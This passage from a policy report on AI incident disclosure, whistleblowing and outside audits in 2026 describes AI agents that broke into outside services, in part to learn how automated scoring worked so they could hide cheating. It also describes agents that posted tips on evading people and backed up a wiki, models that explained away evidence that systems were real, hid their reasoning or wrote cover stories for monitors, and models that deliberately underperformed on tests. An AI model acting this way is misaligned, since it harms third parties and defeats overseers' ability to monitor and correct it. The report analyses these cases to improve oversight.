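| 21 July | OpenAI admits responsibility | The public |
| 28 July | A second victim comes to light, and OpenAI reports that agents used four accounts on other services | The public |
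| 5 August | OpenAI reveals at a security conference that the activity went back to May | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports | The public |

In its admission on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that OpenAI hadn't realised its agent was responsible until after Hugging Face went public. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't name any.

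The dates that OpenAI published in August mostly support Reuters. OpenAI's July statement was accurate that its own alert led it to the agents, but it left out the embarrassing timing. The alert came six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

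OpenAI also first called the more capable of the models "pre-release", then explained a week later that it was a research prototype the company had never meant to release. OpenAI initially said that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test, but the outside investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, so that they could disguise their cheating. In its August account, OpenAI added that its version of the scoring didn't check for this kind of cheating, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

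The OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage didn't know the significance of what another team had seen in late May. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it worked this out afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The investigators counted 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. OpenAI limited the review to 7–13 July, which left out the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems the following week. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's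 report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit, according to Redwood Research.

OpenAI published more than US law required, as Platformer notes, and voluntarily gave outsiders access. As a result, the public record for the week of the attack is unusually good. For the two months before the attack, and the days afterward when the agents were still active, outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's own account.

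### The incidents OpenAI didn't announce

The second victim was a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. Modal's technology chief confirmed the break-in to reporters on the same day OpenAI updated its statement, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

OpenAI's August reports covered only the events around Hugging Face. On 4 September, Reuters reported that a different group of OpenAI agents had turned a German wiki for programmers into a message board (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). Over about two months from May, the agents made more than 15,000 edits, many of them tips on cheating in tests and hiding from people. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents made backups.

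Outside researchers found the edits in late August by searching the web for signs of misbehaving agents. But unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about them for weeks. The sources also said that some company investigators had met resistance, including from legal advisers, when they tried to look more widely. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also said that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and didn't belong in a report about that attack.

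That is a fair reason to leave it out of the report, but not to stay silent. OpenAI acknowledged the "wiki incident" the next day (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents. Even without a standard, OpenAI published a detailed report on Hugging Face, where the victim had already gone public.

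Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague asked OpenAI after the July attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that it refused to answer, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). EU law gives developers of the riskiest models up to 15 days to report a serious incident. The European Commission received a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when. California also has a reporting rule, but the state said that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the rule's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

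Within days, independent researchers had traced agents that seemed to be OpenAI's to at least 12 more websites, according to *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026). Most of what they found was minor. For instance, agents left each other links on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher and used other people's access keys to fetch public crime statistics. But the researchers could find only agents that had left traces on the open web, and could not check for similar behaviour on private systems.

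### Anthropic, Meta and the problem of counting

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside testing partner had mistakenly left the internet connected, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

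The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that it should have included. In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February without knowing about the incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

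Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the systems were real. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic released the full transcript of that case so that others could check its analysis.

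Two more incidents became public in early August. The British government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after a testing company made a configuration mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of further cases of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies, and wants companies to log them systematically.

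Counting reported incidents is a poor way to compare companies, because a company that has reported none may never have looked for any. Anthropic found its fourth incident only while preparing material for an outside review.

### Slowing down training

Both companies said in August that they had slowed some training to improve safety. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had held back its largest planned training run and stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It gave the Hugging Face attack and the dangers of its Astra model as reasons. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, and quoted the company saying its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

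Anthropic followed on 31 August with *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a system to block escape attempts in real time. Most of the training had since resumed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had previously argued it had no immediate need to pause as long as its safeguards worked.

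The same statement describes an earlier freeze in April, when Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of them, such as tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. Anthropic suspects that remaining flaws of this kind contributed to the incidents it reported in July.

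Outsiders can't easily tell how much either company slowed down. OpenAI gave the length of its main pause but not how much of its computing power stood idle, and Anthropic gave only a duration, "several weeks", for training it classed as "higher-risk". A company could truthfully announce a pause that barely slowed its work. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims in general are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR and was one of the Hugging Face investigators, would rather see much more published evidence first and formal verification later. Even one number about a pause would help, such as the share of planned training that didn't happen.

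### What the authorities asked for

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and those of 14 other states wrote to OpenAI on 3 August. They asked the company to preserve 11 kinds of records, including any on earlier warning signs and staff requests for more safeguards, and demanded that it not retaliate against whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop running the type of test that had led to the break-in until it could show it could do so safely.

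The attorneys general asked for a conditional stop to these tests, and Anthropic paused some of its own cyber tests for much the same reason. A permanent stop would be a bad idea, because developers use these tests to find out whether a model can carry out a serious attack. The attorneys general couldn't use their letter to force OpenAI to hand over documents. The letter's account of the attack came from news reports and from what OpenAI and Hugging Face had published, so the states seem to have known little more than the public at that point.

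The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August to find out whether OpenAI's lack of safeguards violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. California opened its own investigation in August, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued in November.

In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the FTC was seeking documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI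 safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said that the investigation could be costly and could change how the company designs its models.

The states' letter, Alabama's subpoena and California's allegations are public, but the companies' answers don't appear to be. As a result, the public has so far learned much less from these investigations than from Hugging Face, Reuters and a few people searching the web.

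Alabama and the FTC are both relying on consumer protection law, which deals with unfair or deceptive conduct. A company's safety promises can become evidence in such a case, so even voluntary promises have some legal force.

### Why internal models are a blind spot

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack would never have had a system card, because OpenAI didn't plan to release it. Without the attack, the public would probably not have learned that the model existed.

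A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. OpenAI has said that external testing sometimes came after broad internal use. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that by November 2026 both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many of their employees doubted the unreleased models could ever be safe to release.

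Tests of a public model may also be a poor guide to how a similar model behaves inside the company. OpenAI ran its July tests without the safeguards it gives customers' models. When it later ran the same kind of test, giving a model ChatGPT's standard instructions and setup could reduce the rate at which it tried to compromise computer systems more than a hundredfold. Someone who examined only the ChatGPT version could have correctly concluded that it was fairly safe, but would have learned almost nothing about the version OpenAI's researchers were using.

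*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) tried to fill this gap. California requires developers to send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, and the EU's code of practice asks how a company has used a model. But neither specifies what information about internal use a company should give. The paper proposes 15 questions about a model's capabilities, its use, its safeguards and the rules that govern it. The table gives one example from each of three of these groups, with the main objection and the paper's answer.

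| Example of a disclosure | Objection | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing power goes to running internal models | Competitors learn the company's strategy and may speed up their own work | Publish rough figures and give exact ones to regulators, or to others under a confidentiality agreement |
| How long models work without human direction | It reveals the company's methods and attracts bad publicity | Publish a summary and give the details to trusted outsiders |
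| Whether staff have tested if a model can fool its monitors | Attackers, or the model itself, could use the information to evade the monitors | Publish a general description and share the rest privately |

Charnock and colleagues suggest new benchmark results after each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Another objection is that regular testing takes a lot of work, but they point out that companies already run the same tests when they release a model.

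The paper answers concerns about trade secrets and security well, but its answer on bad publicity is weaker. It accepts that summaries can't remove the problem but argues that finding risky uses early is in the company's own interest. However, a company can look for risky uses without telling anybody.

The paper's definition may also be too narrow. It covers models that do sensitive work for the developer, such as research, coding or testing other models, even if the public can use them too. This is better than covering only unreleased models, because the danger depends more on what a model can access than on who else has it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, not doing OpenAI's research, so a report written to this definition could have left them out. The most useful thing OpenAI could have disclosed before July was which activities it didn't monitor. It monitored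 many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests.

### Google's training mistake

A training mistake can be even harder for outsiders to discover than an internal model, because it may harm no one and leave no trace online. Google described one such mistake in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026.

Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts in its work, but it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only its reasoning might have thought the training was working. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

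Other companies have made similar mistakes. Anthropic reported that an error had exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the system that rewards the model, and OpenAI has admitted to accidentally grading some of its models' reasoning. Google's report is especially useful because it measures how much the model's behaviour changed. Companies now rely on reading models' reasoning to catch further incidents, so they need to know how easily training can make that reasoning misleading. Cotra observes that AI companies learn about each other's safety methods mostly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult.

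Admitting this mistake was probably less damaging than admitting a break-in would have been, because the mistake harmed no outsiders. The admission is evidence that a company will sometimes volunteer bad news, but not that it would do so after a serious incident.

### Is candour punished?

Some criticism of AI developers has drawn on their own disclosures. The attorneys general quoted OpenAI's own statement in their letter, and the Midas Project based its earlier complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex largely on OpenAI's system card. After Anthropic disclosed its training error, Redwood Research published a critique titled *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought).

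But most of these critics object to the failure rather than to the disclosure, and some try to encourage openness. Redwood Research's author wants Anthropic to keep reporting its mistakes. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing internal use of a model and disclosing this, but complained that the company didn't seem to grasp how serious the problem was. OpenAI drew further criticism for its silence about the wiki. The lawsuits and subpoenas don't settle the question either, because Hugging Face had reported the July attack to the police and the public before OpenAI admitted anything.

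The effect of punishment depends on how likely a hidden mistake is to be discovered. Suppose that admitting a mistake costs a company $10 million in legal fees and lost business, while getting caught hiding it costs $50 million. A company that cared only about money would admit any mistake that had more than a one in five chance of being discovered. If harsher reactions raised the cost of admitting a mistake to $25 million, the company would hide any mistake that had less than an even chance of being discovered.

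The Hugging Face incident could hardly have stayed hidden for long, because the victim was already investigating. OpenAI gambled on keeping the wiki quiet and lost. A training mistake may come out only if an employee talks, so punishing companies that disclose such mistakes would deprive the public of the most information. Regulators could preserve the incentive to disclose by treating a prompt report as a reason for leniency and saving their heaviest penalties for concealment.

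Companies could also decide which kinds of incidents they will report before they know whether a particular one will embarrass them. In September, OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing incidents, and Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process with clear criteria for what it reports and when. If the criteria are specific and public, an outsider who finds another incident like the wiki can check whether the company should already have disclosed it.

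## What employees report and how they are protected

An AI company's employees can know about incidents and unreleased models long before outsiders do. They see test results before the company decides which ones to publish, and they know whether a promised safeguard is running. Some of what the public learned in 2026 came from them. For example, unnamed insiders told Reuters that OpenAI had been slow to realise its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the dates OpenAI later published mostly supported their account.

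In other industries, whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits, according to *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. These figures may not carry over to AI, because wrongdoing there can be harder to recognize. While an accountant who finds a fake invoice knows that something is wrong, a researcher who sees a model behave strangely may not know whether the behavior is dangerous, and there may be no law against it.

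### How testimony can mislead

The employees who speak up aren't a random sample. Suppose two companies together employ 10,000 people, and 2% of them want to stop training new models. A reporter could easily find two dozen sources among those 200. The story could be accurate, but readers would learn very little from it about the other 9,800.

Anonymity protects people who might otherwise lose their jobs. It also stops readers from judging how much a source could have known, or whether two articles rely on the same person. Someone who left after a dispute may describe the company as worse than it was, but their claims may still be true, and bad safety practices may have caused the dispute.

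Owning shares in the company can also affect what employees report. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data in which median pay for Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. The value of that equity, roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year, depends on how well the company does, which gives engineers a strong reason to keep quiet. But it could also encourage them to exaggerate, since warning that a company's models are frighteningly powerful can help promote them.

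Employee testimony is most useful when a document could confirm or refute it, as with a claim about when a team first noticed a problem. An employee's estimate of the chance of human extinction is much harder to use because nobody has a track record of predicting such events.

### The exit agreements of 2024

William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, told a US Senate hearing that September that departing employees would lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company or reveal that they had signed. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), an article in the San Francisco Public Press, recounts this testimony.

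In June 2024, Saunders and 12 other insiders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop discouraging whistleblowers and to create "a verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. The next month, OpenAI faced a separate complaint that its confidentiality agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before they went to regulators. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to prevent this, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

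In July 2024, Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy that October, and Anthropic published its own more than a year later. The Future of Life Institute rates both policies highly for making clear that a confidentiality agreement can't stop someone from reporting a safety problem. But it gives OpenAI zero for fully anonymous reporting that lets investigators reply, so the company still hasn't met one of the letter's main requests.

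### The warnings of 2026

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in posts on X that reached more than 100 million people overnight. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

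In *‘Gambling with our lives’*, Huamani (2026) reports that Coxon denied his warning was a "marketing stunt" and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to her request for comment. Neither news story mentions a secret document or a previously unknown incident, so the resignation is mainly evidence of what one well-placed researcher believed.

Two people who still worked at Anthropic gave more informative replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and isn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

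One objection to the Future of Life Institute's low grades for existential safety is that companies may have better plans than they publish. Hubinger's admission helps to answer it. It is hard to believe that Anthropic has a better unpublished plan when one of the people in charge of the research says there is no plan. He also said this while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, when the admission could have discouraged investors.

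The other major piece of testimony is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article of 24 November. It reports that many employees at the two companies doubt their strongest models can ever be released safely. The article relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning completely or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

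Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about keeping future models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

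Mills doesn't name any of the sources or say how many of them work at each company, and "many employees" could mean 50 people or 2,000. But neither company denies in its quoted reply that staff have these doubts. The July letter on pacing AI development, signed by more than a thousand employees of AI companies, is better evidence that concern is widespread, though people could sign it without believing that a particular model was too dangerous to release.

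Several employees told Mills that executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were, while Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both could be true if senior people worry a lot but feel they can't stop, which is close to how Coxon described Anthropic.

### What company policies promise

By June 2026, only two of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblower policy. Google DeepMind and Meta described theirs in the institute's survey. The institute, with support from AIWI, scored the information it could find on 29 criteria, each from 0 to 10. The table shows the average scores for the four highest-scoring companies.

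| Part of the policy | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report, and how | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Checks that the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

None of the other five companies scored above 1 overall. A zero can mean that a company disclosed nothing, so some of them may have better systems than their scores suggest.

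The institute gave even the leading companies low to middling scores for investigations, though its summary can be read as putting those scores at or near zero. The scores near zero are for checking whether the system works. No company got any points for measuring results, such as how many reports it resolved or how often people suffered for reporting problems. None promised to keep monitoring for retaliation after an investigation ended.

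Anthropic's and OpenAI's reporting policies each include something the other lacks. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, while Anthropic scored zero on both measures. Anthropic offers fully anonymous two-way reporting, but OpenAI does not. OpenAI also scored only 3 for having an independent person receive reports. Transformer had pointed out that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company in a dispute.

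AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page, sets out three levels of openness about whistleblowing:

- At Level 0, a company says that it has a policy and gives a contact address.
- At Level 1, it publishes the policy, including who can report what, who investigates, how long this takes, how to appeal and how to contact the authorities instead.
- At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, the number of retaliation complaints, and the share of people who left the company after reporting something.

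AIWI regards Level 1 as the minimum. Level 2 has precedent, since 54% of companies in a study of about 70 Dutch firms publish statistics on their whistleblowing cases. Level 2 also matters more, because employees may be too afraid to use even an excellent policy. In AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders, a large share didn't know about or understand their company's system, and its research suggests that some suspect reporting is a trap. One former insider said that managers automatically found out who had attended whistleblowing training. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity may be unusually distrustful, but a company with better evidence could publish it.

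The institute's reviewers also found that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud didn't match their policies. Meta won an emergency arbitration ruling that bars a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company, with a $50,000 penalty per breach. OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed a planned feature for erotic content, though it gave an unrelated reason. A Google engineer says he lost his job because he protested against military work, but the company denies this. A judge dismissed another Google employee's whistleblowing claim.

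None of these cases involves catastrophic risk, and several are disputed, so they are weak evidence of how a company would treat someone who reported a dangerous model. The institute found no recent public retaliation cases at Anthropic. That is mildly reassuring, but a company that silenced people effectively would also have no public cases.

### What California law protects

If an employee discovers that an unreleased model has been switching off the software that monitors it, their protection under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, depends partly on their job.

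| | Any employee | Employee responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
|---|---|---|
| What they can report | A suspected breach of the law, including SB 53 | The same, plus a serious danger from a catastrophic risk |
| To whom, outside the company | A government or law enforcement agency | For the added danger, the state attorney general or a federal authority |
| To whom, inside the company | A manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem | The same, plus an anonymous channel at large developers |

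If the company had promised in its safety framework to monitor the model and wasn't doing so, any employee could report it, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If the company had broken no rule, only someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" would have protection under SB 53. LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this phrase could cover a few members of the safety team or everyone who works on information security, and a court may have to decide which. The law normally doesn't cover contractors, even though AI companies often hire them to test models.

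The employee would also need reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could pass the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. LawAI notes that these conditions exclude a risk of 49 deaths and a cyberattack of any size that a person directs.

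The OpenAI staff who saw agents reaching the internet in May 2026 would probably have struggled to meet this test. Nobody had been hurt, and staff would have needed a lot of confidence to tell the attorney general that agents leaving each other notes could cause $1 billion in damage. An ordinary employee might have found it easier to argue that OpenAI wasn't following its framework.

Large developers must give monthly updates to anyone who reports through the anonymous channel. They must also share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, but not with an officer or director accused in the report. This sharing could be one of the law's more useful provisions, because bad news can reach the top even if middle managers don't want to pass it on. Reports to the authorities may achieve less. LawAI warns that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken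 the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

SB 53 doesn't protect employees who go to a journalist or post on social media, as Coxon and Mills's sources did. Ganz and Koch want much stronger laws, but even they don't recommend protecting such disclosures in the United States, because doing so would be unprecedented there.

### What a whistleblower can win

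An employee who claims retaliation has to show that the report was probably one of the reasons the company acted against them. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. This helps employees a great deal because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an employee who wins may recover legal fees.

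LawAI reports that the state can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliation, while other violations of SB 53 carry fines of up to $1 million each. The median Anthropic engineer earns more than $10,000 a week. The threat of a lawsuit matters more, but it is uncertain how much an employee could recover. LawAI expects an employee who wins to receive damages, whereas a commentary in Tech Policy Press criticises the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages and predicts further litigation over the question.

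Ganz and Koch identify some gaps that matter especially at AI companies:

- SB 53 doesn't mention lost equity. Courts may well compensate for it, but an employee deciding whether to speak up would want to know in advance.
- Many AI researchers in the United States depend on their employer for a visa. Someone who loses both the job and the visa may have to fight the case from abroad.
- Safety researchers report problems as part of their normal work, so a company could argue that they were just doing their jobs and don't count as whistleblowers.

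### How late amendments narrowed the law

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, limited the new protections to employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents and raised the threshold for what they could report. When Winshell asked about the changes, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he couldn't recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved.

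Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He argued that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly, and that AI companies had legitimate worries about trade secrets and bad publicity. SB 53 lessens the worry about secrets because it protects reports to managers or government officials but not to the press, and it exempts the protected reports from California's public records law.

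Two groups that had supported early drafts of SB 53, the Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, were disappointed by the final text. Winshell compared SB 53 with federal laws on aviation, cars and railways, which protect contractors as well as employees and let them report any safety hazard. These are fair criticisms, but the article goes too far when its comparison table lists employees as "not protected" before harm occurs. SB 53 covers reports of a catastrophic danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone, and reports of lawbreaking whether or not anyone was hurt.

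New York's general whistleblower law has a simpler standard. It protects employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of deaths.

### Federal and European protection

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Senate in May 2025 with some support from both parties. Around the end of that year, Transformer wrote that new federal protections were unlikely to pass soon because the Trump administration was more interested in stopping states from regulating AI. The bill doesn't appear to have become law by early December 2026. Existing federal protections for people who report financial wrongdoing might help some AI employees. They may become more useful as AI companies go public, because a false statement about safety could then also mislead investors.

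The European Union is further ahead in protecting whistleblowers. Its 2019 Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law. Whoever receives a report must acknowledge it within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. The directive also protects whistleblowers' relatives, which LawAI considers important in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. The AI Act includes provisions for whistleblowers at AI companies, and in late 2025 the EU launched a secure online tool for reporting concerns about AI.

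Protection still depends heavily on location. SB 53 covers only people with employment contracts under California law, so it would normally not cover a researcher at Google DeepMind's London office, even if it covered a colleague in California who worked on the same model.

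## Outside testing and audits

Outside testers risk less than employees, who may lose their jobs for contradicting a company about its models. But testers usually need the company's permission to see anything that ordinary customers can't. The value of their findings depends heavily on what the company lets them examine and publish.

### Testing, reviewing and auditing

People use the word "audit" for at least three activities, which need different access and support different conclusions.

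| Activity | Question | Access needed | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Can the model do something dangerous, and does it tend to? | Many attempts at the task, and ideally the model's written reasoning and a version without safeguards | Testers found no danger with the time and methods they had |
| Reviewing a risk report | Does the company's evidence support its conclusion? | The unredacted report, the data behind it, and staff who answer questions | The conclusion follows if the company's data are accurate and complete |
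| Auditing compliance | Did the company follow its own rules? | Decision records, logs, interviews and the systems themselves | The company followed its rules in the areas and period examined |

A test that finds a dangerous capability in a model is more reliable than one that finds none. If a tester gets a working cyberattack out of a model, the model can produce one. But if the model succeeds in only 1% of attempts, a tester who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 37% chance of seeing only failures. It takes about 300 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%. Extra attempts won't help if the model recognises the test and deliberately does badly.

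A reviewer of a risk report can catch bad reasoning but normally has to work with data the company collected. Compliance auditors can find broken promises, but a company with weak rules will pass easily. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor with OpenAI's records could have checked before the release which safeguards were running, but somebody would still have had to decide what the disputed clause meant.

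### Who tests, who pays and who may publish

Government institutes do some of the testing before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have found safety problems that developers fixed before releasing their models. Nonprofits and companies, such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, also test models or supply the tests.

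The paper's survey of practice in December 2025 found that most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. They usually assessed a system at a single point in time, and companies often updated their systems without asking for another assessment. Contracts were mostly confidential, and some system cards didn't name the testers. Evaluators depended on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, and companies had a lot of influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. A tester can therefore have a reason to be lenient even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, because a harsh report might mean losing access to the next model.

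Outside testing is improving in some respects. A new standard for evaluators, AEF-1, prohibits payment that depends on the findings and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers.

The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in July 2026, partly because OpenAI works with a range of outside testers. But its grade was only a C+, the same letter grade as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some companies' safety frameworks still lacked independent audits. The institute credited Anthropic with committing to third-party audits and advised Google DeepMind and Meta to set up audits of their own.

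METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the danger that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and examine non-public evidence. Each company received a private report and decided which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but METR says the companies "had no editorial control" over the public version. This improved on earlier arrangements by giving outsiders more freedom to publish, although companies can still affect what readers conclude by withholding evidence. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

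Outside review often remains optional. For example, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not used it.

### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, starting with a pilot in 2025. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is especially useful because METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought the evidence for it was inadequate.

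Anthropic had argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer show its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it.

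Anthropic gave METR a private document with the survey questions, details of how it had followed up with respondents, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring for faster AI research. METR could also ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared chat channel. It had several objections:

- The lowest answer that staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer.
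- Five of the 16 had first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted these five, but not the people whose answers implied less risk, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question.
- The survey's wording may have nudged people towards low answers, for instance by asking about abilities "we don't expect to see".
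- AI could speed up progress dangerously without replacing researchers completely. It might run every experiment while people still chose the overall direction.
- Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields, such as weapons research, without giving an argument for this.

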